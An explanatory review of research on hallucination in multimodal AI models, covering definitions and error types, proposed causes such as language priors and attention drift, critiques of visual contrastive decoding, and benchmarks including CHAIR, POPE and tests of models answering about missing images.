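# Research directions for reducing hallucination in multimodal general-purpose AI: retrieval, calibration and training data

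## What counts as a hallucination in a system that takes images, video and sound?

A multimodal model is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that takes images, video or sound as input as well as text. It can caption a photograph, answer questions about a chart or summarise a film clip. Some of its answers contain hallucinations, which are statements presented as true that neither the input nor the facts support. Three research programmes aim to reduce these errors. Retrieval adds documents or images from an outside store to the model's input before it answers. Calibration is meant to make the model's confidence match its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Work on training data changes the examples the model learns from.

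The word "hallucination" predates multimodal AI. In psychology, it means an experience that resembles perception but has no external stimulus. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min et al., 2025) traces its first use in computer vision to programs that sharpen low-resolution images by filling in plausible detail, where the invented detail was useful. In machine translation, it meant an error in which the translation was unrelated to the source sentence. As language models improved, the word spread to fluent output that is false, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025).

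A user uploads a photograph of the glass pyramid in the courtyard of the Louvre in Paris, with nobody in the frame, and asks three models to describe it. One says that a woman in a red coat is standing by the entrance. Another calls the building one of the Egyptian pyramids. The third correctly names the Louvre but says the pyramid opened in 1979, which is ten years too early. All three descriptions may read equally well. Anyone who looks at the picture can catch the invented woman, but catching the wrong name requires knowing the building, and catching the wrong date requires a reference book.

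### From photograph to sentence

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) outlines the most common design, which joins an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder, a neural network already trained on pictures, cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its visual content. An image 336 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square, yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The connector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the connector is a small network that transforms the vectors directly. In InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, it is a module with trainable queries that extract information from the patches.

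The language model receives the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step t it computes a probability for every possible next token,

p(yₜ | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where v stands for the image vectors, q for the question and the y's for the tokens of the answer. It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Once "a woman in a" is part of the answer, the next token depends on those words as well as on the photograph, and nothing in this loop compares the finished sentence with the picture.

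Some models have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B feeds raw image patches to the language model through a single linear transformation, and Bai and colleagues place Google's Gemini in the same family of models trained end to end. They note that the training details of such closed systems are unknown, so the three-part outline is a better guide to small open models than to the leading commercial ones. Models typically handle video by encoding a series of sampled frames, and developers usually add an audio encoder for sound.

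Training runs in stages:

- Pre-training teaches the language model to predict the next token over vast amounts of text; the connector then learns from image–caption pairs, usually while the encoder and language model stay frozen.
- Instruction tuning continues the training on examples that pair an image and a request with a good response.
- Preference training uses pairs of responses, one of them marked as better, to make the preferred kind more likely.
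- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model when its answer to, say, a geometry problem matches a known solution.

Developers have extended post-training for step-by-step reasoning from text models to multimodal ones. *MM-THEBench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination during such reasoning, cites studies that found the written-out steps do not always help.

### Wrong about the picture, wrong about the world

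A faithfulness error contradicts the image, video or sound supplied, or adds something absent from it. The woman in the red coat is a faithfulness error. A factual error is false about the world regardless of the input, such as the 1979 opening date, which no photograph could make true.

A claim can also be true of the world but unfaithful to the picture. Three small pyramids stand around the large one at the Louvre, but if a photograph shows only two of them, a description that counts three does not match it. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers on text summarisation had already made this distinction, counting an unsupported passage in a summary as a hallucination even if it was correct.

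The wrong name is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues use almost exactly this case, a picture of the Louvre that a model identifies as the Egyptian pyramids, and call it a factual error because the appearance of landmarks is general knowledge. Fuxiao Liu's doctoral thesis, *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), does the same with a photo of Joe Biden that a model labels as Barack Obama. This classification has some merit, but "this is an Egyptian pyramid" would be true of a different photograph, which makes it a faithfulness error on the definition above. The remedy may still lie outside the picture, since a model that has never learned what the Louvre looks like gains little from a closer look at the pixels and perhaps a good deal from a labelled reference photo. Such mistakes also lead to others. If the model goes on to date the building to the third millennium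 BC, the date fits the pyramid it named, and correcting the date alone would leave the description wrong.

Liu and colleagues blame much of the confusion on assumptions that evaluators leave unstated, and they offer a definition that makes them explicit. It needs a reference world W, which is whatever the evaluator treats as the truth (a document, a database, an image, the real world). It needs a view, which fixes how much of that world the model can observe. And it needs a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when two disagree. Each claim c in an answer to an input x then receives a value

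T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown},

and the answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false. Their example is a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. If the passage has the last word, the reply is a hallucination; if the real world does, it is correct.

In a thesis, Fuxiao Liu describes a doctored image of Peking duck in which a logo reads "Guangxi" instead of "Beijing". Two 2023 models, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, still associated the dish with Beijing, which Liu counts as hallucination. It is one only if the models should have relied on the logo over the history of the dish, and that depends on what the user wanted to know.

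Claims with the value "unknown" cause more trouble in practice. Suppose a photograph shows a woman, and the model adds that she is waiting for a friend, which nothing in the picture confirms or refutes. The addition is a hallucination if the term covers everything the input fails to support, but not under the definition of Liu and colleagues, which counts only false claims. Fuxiao Liu's thesis, which gives the example of a man on a street with the caption "He is heading to work", compares such claims to the "neutral" label in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The thesis studies only claims the image can verify, noting that annotators may disagree about the rest. This makes the scores cleaner, but an unverifiable claim can still mislead a reader who takes it for an observation.

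Whether a claim counts as a hallucination also depends on its wording. Liu and colleagues say an evaluator must distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and they would score a hedged claim only if it is falsifiable, as "X is 70% likely to be true" would be. Invention is not always a fault, either. Bai and colleagues discuss the idea that these models are dream machines whose inventions could serve creative work. A short story about the woman in the red coat, written on request, does not present its inventions as true.

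### Objects, attributes, relations and counts

Most research on faithfulness concerns objects, and the surveys sort errors by what the description gets wrong, though their schemes differ. Bai and colleagues divide errors into category (an object that is missing from the image, or the wrong kind of object), attribute (a wrong property of a real object) and relation (a wrong connection between real objects). Chen and colleagues sort them by level of visual detail, from single objects up to the whole scene. The two schemes apply to the Louvre photograph as follows.

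| Error in the description | Bai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who is not there | category | object level |
| Three small pyramids where the frame shows two | attribute | object level |
| Clear glass described as copper-coloured | attribute | attribute level |
| A small pyramid placed to the left of the large one when it is to the right | relation | scene level |

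Researchers disagree about how to classify counting errors. Some give them a class of their own, while Bai and colleagues treat number as an attribute and Chen and colleagues treat it as basic information about the object. If a scheme treats number as an attribute, a method could halve "attribute errors" without reducing errors about colour or shape.

These schemes mostly do not cover omissions. A description that leaves out the small pyramids is incomplete, and Bai and colleagues list missing objects as a failure, but they set it aside because people mind it less. In a captioning contest for film clips, human judges cared more about correctness than about detail. Self-contradiction gets more attention. Fuxiao Liu gives the example of a model that describes a person as wearing red and later as wearing a blue jacket, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, include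 logical inconsistency in their definition. If the two statements describe the same garment in a single photograph, at least one of them is also a faithfulness error.

### What video and sound add

Suppose the user films the courtyard instead. A guard unlocks the door, and then a cleaner walks in. A model can identify both people but reverse the order of events, report a ten-second wait as a minute, or count one knock as three. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, calls such errors dynamic distortion, a class that also includes merging two people or two scenes into one. Its other class, content fabrication, covers events that the footage does not show, such as cooking that a model infers just from seeing a kitchen. The classes differ in whether the footage contains visual evidence for the event. For example, "The person is standing up"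 is a distortion if the footage shows the person sitting down, and a fabrication if it shows the person doing neither.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for text models that names images and audio as a direction for later work, gives an example of an audio hallucination: a transcript with words that nobody spoke. Sound can also lead a model to give a description that doesn't match the picture. Huang and colleagues describe models that report an action because of a background noise, or infer an emotion from the tone of a voice when the face shows something else. They class both as fabrication, which treats the picture as the standard for correctness. But the soundtrack is also input. If a dog barks off camera, the input supports "a dog is barking nearby" but not "the video shows a dog". An evaluator who has not decided beforehand how to handle conflicts between sound and picture could mark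 both statements as hallucinations.

### Who proposes the three programmes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and a multimodal AGI would do it from images and sound as well as text. There is no agreed test for either. Because experiments need an existing system, the research studies current general-purpose models, usually called "multimodal large language models" or "large vision-language models". Evidence that a remedy works on a small open model does not show that it works on a leading commercial one, let alone on a more capable system.

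The surveys and the thesis agree fairly well on what to try. Bai and colleagues put training data first among their future directions, calling for more data, with greater variety and the biases removed, to make a model less likely to add the woman. They also review retrieval, which extends a model's knowledge without retraining and so suits errors like the wrong opening date. Fuxiao Liu's thesis repeats both recommendations and values retrieval most in fields where training data are scarce or private. Liu ends by hoping for models that adjust their confidence to the reliability of each input, which would matter when a model names the building from a blurred photo. *InEx* (2025), which introduces its own correction method, criticizes earlier remedies for often producing overconfident outputs and for modeling uncertainty poorly.

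The calibration programme aims to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, but some papers use "calibration" in other senses. Bai and colleagues and Fuxiao Liu call for it in their lists of future work, where they mean rebalancing datasets. In *InEx*, "logit calibration" means adjusting the raw scores of candidate tokens while the model generates text.

The field also includes work outside the three programmes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) groups remedies by when they act: during training, while the model generates text, or after it has finished. Huang and colleagues want video encoders that retain more information about motion, and training that separates what the footage shows from what usually happens. *HalluScope* (2026) criticises treating detection and repair as separate stages, and proposes diagnosing each error by its location, type and cause. In a chapter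 on combining several image encoders in one model, Fuxiao Liu finds that extra encoders generally improve results, including on a test for invented objects.

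## Why do these models say things their input does not support?

Researchers have proposed four causes that operate while a model produces its answer. The model may follow a language prior, an expectation learned from text about what people usually say. It may attend less to the image as the text gets longer. The image encoder may lose relevant detail. The network may also recognise a person or place too late to recall what it learned about them from text. Training contributes too, through flawed captions and through scoring that rewards guessing. Most of the tests below used open models with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), often LLaVA-1.5.

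### Language priors

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models a picture of a black banana among colourful fruit and gradually added random noise to it. As the noise grew, the probability of "black" fell and the models favoured "yellow" and "green", the colours bananas usually have in text.

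The second test concerned COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that much of the training data is based on. Some objects are far more common in COCO than others, and some tend to appear together. With noisy images, the models more often hallucinated objects that are common in COCO, and when a picture showed a dining table, they hallucinated objects that usually appear with one. The models could have learned the banana's colour from text alone, but the objects hallucinated with the table reflect an imbalance in the image data, which developers could correct.

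Noise weakens the visual evidence, so both tests show what a model relies on when that evidence is poor. They do not show that the prior causes errors on a clear photograph. For that case, Leng and colleagues developed a way of generating text that uses the comparison between clear and noisy images.

### Visual contrastive decoding

At each step, the model gives every candidate token a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and combines the results:

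score = (1 + a) × logit with the real image − a × logit with the distorted image.

The constant a sets the strength of the contrast, and Leng and colleagues used a = 1. Suppose a photograph shows a spoon beside a plate. With the real image, "fork" has a logit of 2.0 and "spoon" has 1.8, so "fork" is the most probable word. With the distorted copy, "fork" falls only to 1.9, while "spoon" falls to 0.8. The new score is 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 for "fork" and 2 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 2.8 for "spoon". The model now chooses "spoon", whose score depended more on the picture. The method needs no retraining, but running the model again on the distorted copy roughly doubles the computation.

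The subtraction has a basis in probability theory. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, define the language prior as P(y | x), the probability of an answer y to a question x with the image removed. For an image v, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | v, x) / P(y | x) = P(v | y, x) / P(v | x).

The left side compares the answer's probability with and without the image. The right side measures how much better the image fits that answer than it fits the question alone. The decoding formula subtracts logarithms, which is equivalent to dividing the probabilities. But the equation's reference term contains no image, whereas a noisy photograph still contains some of the picture. If the objects are still visible through the noise, the subtraction removes part of the visual evidence along with the prior.

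Contrastive decoding can also promote nonsense words that happen to score very low with the distorted image. Leng and colleagues therefore add a cutoff, the plausibility constraint, which discards every token that has less than a tenth of the top token's probability when the model receives the real image.

The main benchmark was POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about absent objects. On COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial version, where the absent objects often accompany the ones in the picture.

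A hallucination on this test is a "yes" about an absent object, and its rate can be calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said "yes" to about 15% of the absent objects with ordinary decoding and about 22% with the contrastive method. Its accuracy rose only because it also said "yes" to more of the objects that were present (83% instead of 73%). InstructBLIP, another open model, improved as intended, with its wrong "yes" answers falling from about 27% to 20%.

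### Where the gains came from

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination. Leng and colleagues had compared it with direct sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding as their baseline, which always takes the most probable token. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the COCO questions whose absent objects were chosen at random, when the correct share is 50%. Contrastive decoding raised that share to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. Contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

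With noisy COCO images, the model answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time, although the noise was meant to bring out hallucinated objects. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores from the noisy image, and because those scores lean towards "no", this pushes the final answer towards "yes", whatever the picture shows. As a control, Yin and colleagues added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. This prompt is not a remedy for hallucination, yet it raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 86.7% to 90.2%, while contrastive decoding raised it to 89.2%.

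The cutoff accounts for much of the rest. In one of their examples, the model is asked about a cell phone that is not in the image and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so direct sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cutoff removes every token below 9.12%, a tenth of 91.2%, so "yes" is removed and the model always answers correctly. On the GQA questions, the cutoff alone improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's sampled answers by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. That is nearly all of contrastive decoding's gain on two of the three versions of the test, but little more than half on the third (1.6 of 2.8 points), so the critique is slightly overstated there. The main experiments also left out InstructBLIP, whose wrong "yes" answers had fallen. The cutoff might explain that drop too, since Leng and colleagues measured it against direct sampling.

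Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the critique of contrastive decoding to captions and to the model's internals. They tested the original method and two variants, one that adds a misleading instruction to the prompt and one that keeps only the least informative parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" to 257 POPE questions, and the original method pushed the score further towards "yes" on 96.5% of them. Adding the same constant to every question's score gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods.

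For captions, they counted how many mentioned at least one object that the photograph does not contain:

| Model | Direct sampling | Visual contrastive decoding | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 28.8% | 22.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5% | 33.5% | 29.4% |

Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size reduced LLaVA-1.5's figure to 51.4%. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast carries no information about hallucination. That conclusion is a little strong for the two variants, which ranked wrong "yes" answers above right ones somewhat better than chance. Still, whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in the variants' adjustments. The analysis of the network's interior also covers only one model.

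Later papers have mostly changed what the method subtracts. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which repeats the finding of Yin and colleagues, lists references built from noisy images, no image, altered instructions and the network's own earlier layers. *Residual Decoding* drops the second run and combines the current scores with those from the preceding steps, where the right answer often already ranks high. It reports an average accuracy gain of 7.84 points over regular decoding on three models. But it applies the same cutoff, so it also needs to be compared with the cutoff alone.

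In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the image features with zeros to find tokens whose probability hardly depends on the image, then penalise those tokens. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 82.6% with this method and 83.6% with one of the baselines, beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence. Their precision and recall figures imply that wrong "yes" answers rose from about 9% of the absent objects with beam search to 17% with the method, so the shift towards "yes" remained. Their best result is on MMHal-Bench, a test with free-form answers, where the method scored 3.55 and the best competitor 1.69. They urge caution about this result because one GPT-based judge graded all 96 answers.

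Another approach is to correct the bias explicitly. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a less biased share of "yes" answers without running the model a second time for comparison.

### Attention to the image

Attention weights determine how much each image patch and each earlier word contributes to the next token. The weights add up to one, so as the answer gets longer, the image shares that total with more words. On this account, a caption starts out faithful to the image and then relies increasingly on the text already generated.

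Zhao and colleagues measured the image's effect on the output by comparing the log-probability of each token with the real image and with a zeroed one. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, the average gap between the two fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second. Assuming natural logarithms, the image multiplied a token's probability by about 1.5 in the first half and by only 1.07 in the second. In Shikra, another 7-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 1.13 to 0.41. InstructBLIP showed almost no gap at any point, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its connector.

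Drift would shrink the gap, but so would ordinary good writing. After "a man is riding a wave on a", a model can predict "surfboard" with little help from the picture, even when the picture shows one. The gap was also a weak predictor of which tokens were hallucinated. On 50 COCO images its AUROC was 0.588, meaning that it ranked a hallucinated token as less dependent on the image than a correct one in 58.8% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

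Attention can also drift from layer to layer while the network computes a single token. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mapped this drift in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 COCO images. In the middle layers, certain attention heads (parallel units within a layer) focused on the relevant region. In the last layers, the focus scattered and came to resemble the uninformative pattern of the first layer. The proposed remedy increases the attention weights on regions found in the middle layers and reduces the weights on regions picked out by the early layers.

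The total amount of attention to the image appears to be a poor guide to whether a model will hallucinate. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The bat was not there, but the model answered "yes" with a probability of 58%, and attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' claim that attention to the image shrinks towards zero in the deep layers.

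Cao and colleagues then took questions the model got wrong on MME, another yes/no benchmark, and read off the answer at individual layers. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer in 7.7% of cases, and the layer whose attention varied most smoothly across the image did so in 43%. They interpret this as a sign that the correct answer appears briefly inside the network. However, random guessing on yes/no questions would be right half the time, so 43% is weak evidence that the layer encodes the correct answer.

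*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test by intervening on the computation. The output of an attention head is a sum over the positions it attends to, so it splits exactly into an image part and a text part. Cheng and colleagues measure what each part contributes by switching it off and recording how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changes. In some heads, the image part counts against an answer while the text part counts for it, and the text part can outweigh the image part even when the head attends strongly to the image. Weakening only the text part in those heads reduced hallucinations on five benchmarks. To keep the method fast, they estimate these effects from gradients during generation instead of switching off every head in turn.

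### Details the encoder loses

The encoder may not pass on the detail that a question is about. A house number in the background of a photograph may cover only a few pixels of a single patch, and if the patch's vector does not record it, later attention layers cannot recover it. The model can then only guess from what house numbers usually look like. The resulting error is indistinguishable from one caused by a language prior, and the noise experiments of Leng and colleagues imitate this loss of detail.

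Information about everyday objects in an image seems to reach the network. Bendre and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to tell whether the object named in a POPE question was in the picture. The probes succeeded from layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5-7B onwards, while the wrong "yes" became readable only around layer 12. So the evidence was generally present in the network before an answer formed. Subtracting the scores computed from the distorted image did not exploit this evidence, because much of it survived the distortion and cancelled out.

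POPE's questions are about whole objects such as chairs and phones, which a coarse encoding can preserve. Small print, counts and positions are harder to preserve. Fuxiao Liu's gains from extra encoders suggest that a single encoder leaves out some visual information. Applying the same probes to the encoder's output for small or fine details would measure how much.

### Recognising the Louvre too late

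A model that names the Louvre pyramid correctly but dates it to 1979 may have learned the right date during text training. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such errors. When a user types "Perito Moreno Glacier", early layers of the language model retrieve associated facts, such as the glacier's location in Argentina. When the user supplies a photograph instead, the network may not identify the glacier until its middle layers, which come after the layers that hold those facts.

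They tested this with a pool of 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia. Each model first had to name what the image showed, and the researchers discarded every question where it failed, so that recognition errors would not count as recall errors. They then compared the model's answers with those of the language model it was built on, which received the same questions in text. Models trained on images from the start have no separate language model, so the researchers compared their answers to image and text versions of the questions. Of the 14 models, 11 recalled fewer facts from images. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

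| Model | From text | From an image | From an image, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 |

Size alone does not close the gap between image and text answers, as Pixtral-Large shows. Reasoning in words closes it in several models, presumably because it turns the image into a written name that the early layers can use. Reasoning also improved the text answers slightly, to 72% for Pixtral-Large and 79% for GPT-4o, and both models' image answers caught up with these higher figures.

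Venhoff and colleagues found that probes could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle-to-late layers in three LLaVA models, but could do so from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They then copied early-layer outputs from the original language models into the LLaVA models, on questions that only the language models had answered correctly. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions.

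Timing may not be the whole problem, because moving the LLaVA models' own later image representations back to earlier layers recovered only 13%. Those representations may also be in a form that the early layers cannot use.

### What follows for retrieval, calibration and data

Retrieval suits late recognition best. Once a model has named the Louvre, it can use that name to find a document that gives the date in text, so its early layers no longer have to supply it. For a strong model, writing the name down before answering may be enough without retrieval. Retrieval helps much less when the encoder has lost a detail, such as the house number in a private photograph, because no encyclopedia records it. It may even worsen a language prior, since every retrieved passage adds text that competes with the image. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language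 Models* (2025) retrieves images instead of text. It drafts a caption, checks the objects in it with a separate object detector, and uses an image database to help adjust the token scores.

The yes/no experiments suggest that if one constant matches contrastive decoding, a developer can calibrate a model simply by adjusting the threshold for "yes" on a set of known answers, and skip the second run. The same constant will not suit every dataset, as the opposite results on COCO and GQA show. For open-ended captions, token probabilities are a doubtful basis for calibration. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on 50 images, the model's confidence in a token had an AUROC of 0.401 for detecting hallucinations, which is worse than chance.

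Changing the training data, for instance by adding images of dining tables without forks, addresses the imbalances in COCO most directly. Fixing late recognition may require far more data. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL avoids this problem because its developers trained it on over 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data, which few research groups can match. Recovering lost detail requires a better encoder or a sharper image, because training on captions that mention what the encoder cannot represent would teach the model to guess.

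Several proposals aim to separate the causes of hallucination. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, recommends changing one thing at a time. In an otherwise identical prompt, a researcher can supply a verified passage, replace it with a plausible false one, or move it elsewhere. The results show whether the model lacked the evidence, relied on the wrong source or failed to use what it had. Yin and colleagues want researchers to report how many correct answers a remedy turns wrong, and Bendre and colleagues want every decoding method compared with greedy decoding and random noise as controls. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", so a model that always says "yes" gets no pair right.

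Existing tests of the four causes mostly use different questions and images, so they cannot show which cause matters most for a given error. Running them on the same wrong answers would help separate the causes. Probing the encoder's output would show whether the encoder kept the detail, removing the image would show whether the prior alone produces the same answer, and typing the name of the building would show whether recall was the problem.

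## How is hallucination measured, and what can a score hide?

Most published figures on invented objects come from two measures. CHAIR compares the objects in a model's captions with a list of what the photograph contains, and POPE scores a model's answers to yes/no questions about objects. Both measure how often the model is wrong, but not whether its right answers came from the photograph. Researchers check that by testing the model without the photograph.

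### Counting objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR for COCO, where annotators had marked 80 kinds of object. A program searches each caption for the names of those objects and their synonyms. It then checks each one against the annotators' marks and against captions that people wrote for the same photograph, and calculates two shares:

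object-level CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

caption-level CHAIR = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Suppose a model writes two captions. The first mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, but the photograph has no bench. The second correctly mentions a cat and a sofa. One of the five objects mentioned is absent, so the object-level hallucination rate is 20%. One of the two captions contains an error, so the caption-level rate is 50%. A researcher could truthfully report either figure as the hallucination rate. The caption percentages that Bendre and colleagues reported for contrastive decoding are caption-level rates.

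The caption-level figure also rises with caption length. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, a caption that mentions 3 objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one that mentions 12 has a 46% chance. A developer can therefore lower the score by making captions shorter, and CHAIR does not penalise the objects left out. It also does not count objects outside the 80 kinds, or wrong colours, positions or actions.

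*AMBER* (Wang et al., 2023) fills some of these gaps. It reports CHAIR together with coverage, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, so a model that mentions few objects scores badly on coverage. It also includes yes/no questions about attributes and relations.

Answers to medical questions are rarely just lists of objects. Chen and colleagues note that some evaluations of medical models use general measures of text similarity, such as BERTScore. These compare the answer's wording with that of a reference, so "there is a fracture" may score well against "there is no fracture", which means the opposite but differs by only one word.

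### Yes/no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which avoids searching captions. The contrastive decoding experiments used its random and adversarial versions. A third version draws the absent objects from the most common ones in the dataset.

A model that says "yes" to everything scores 50% accuracy, because half of the questions concern absent objects. Many papers also report F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). For this model precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so

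F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

On POPE, a model that always says "no" has the same accuracy as one that always says "yes", but its F1 is 0. F1 therefore favours models that tend to answer "yes", which is the error POPE was designed to detect. Accuracy can also hide this error. For example, contrastive decoding raised both LLaVA-1.5's accuracy and its rate of wrong "yes" answers.

POPE takes its labels from COCO, whose annotators sometimes overlooked objects. If they missed a chair in the background, POPE counts a model's correct "yes" as a hallucination. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated the images in *RePOPE* and found that the errors were unevenly spread across the parts of the test, and that the corrected labels noticeably changed the ranking of models. If one "absent" label in 20 were wrong, a perfect model would score 97.5% and appear to hallucinate on 5% of the absent objects.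 Several of the gains in the dispute over contrastive decoding were smaller than that 2.5-point loss.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes it harder to score well from memory. It includes edited versions of charts, maps and other images, and its strictest scores require a model to answer the same question correctly for every version. GPT-4V, then a leading model, did this for 31% of questions.

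### Current models and missing parts

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) applies a similar idea to nine models from 2026. Each edited image lacks an essential part of the object it shows, which for a bicycle could be the front wheel. The model has to report whether the part is visible. The figures below are percentages for five of the nine models.

| Model | Correct on the original image | Correct when the part is missing | Reports the missing part as visible |
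|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 42.7 | 39.2 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 57.1 |

In the remaining cases the models chose a third answer, which was also wrong for an edited image. The nine models were right about the missing part 50.6% of the time on average. All five of these models would have scored above 96% on a test with only the original photographs.

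The result shows that language priors still affect recent models, but the images are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not indicate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The nine models also do not include Astra and Fable, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The averages are much more reliable than any single answer. When the researchers ran the test twice, the models changed their verdict on 5% to 23% of the images, but no model's overall rate moved by more than 4 points.

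### Questions that need no picture

Researchers have known for about a decade that models can answer many visual questions from the text alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces efforts to address this back to 2017, when dataset builders began rebalancing their questions so that the most common answer was no longer a safe guess. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of the questions and sampled eight answers to each. The models still got 66.7% right on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. Some questions could be answered from their wording or answer options, and others from general knowledge.

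*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when an image is missing and they aren't told. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 visual questions without images, 10 in each of 20 categories that range from radiology to number plates. One of them is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, a confident description of an image that was never supplied.

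The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which add false detail to a real input, from mirages, which invent the input itself. A mirage may be correct. For example, if an X-ray fails to upload and the model reports "no fracture", that could be true of the patient. The report is still a hallucination in the broad sense, because nothing the model received supports it.

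Prompt wording had a large effect. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through developer interfaces, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

In a test of medical bias, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro that one image was attached when none was. They asked it 200 times each to diagnose a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diseases together were more common, including heart attacks and melanoma that would need urgent treatment. The test resembles a failed upload in software that still reports an attachment, but it does not show how the model would respond to a patient who forgot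 to attach the picture.

### The mirage score

For established benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

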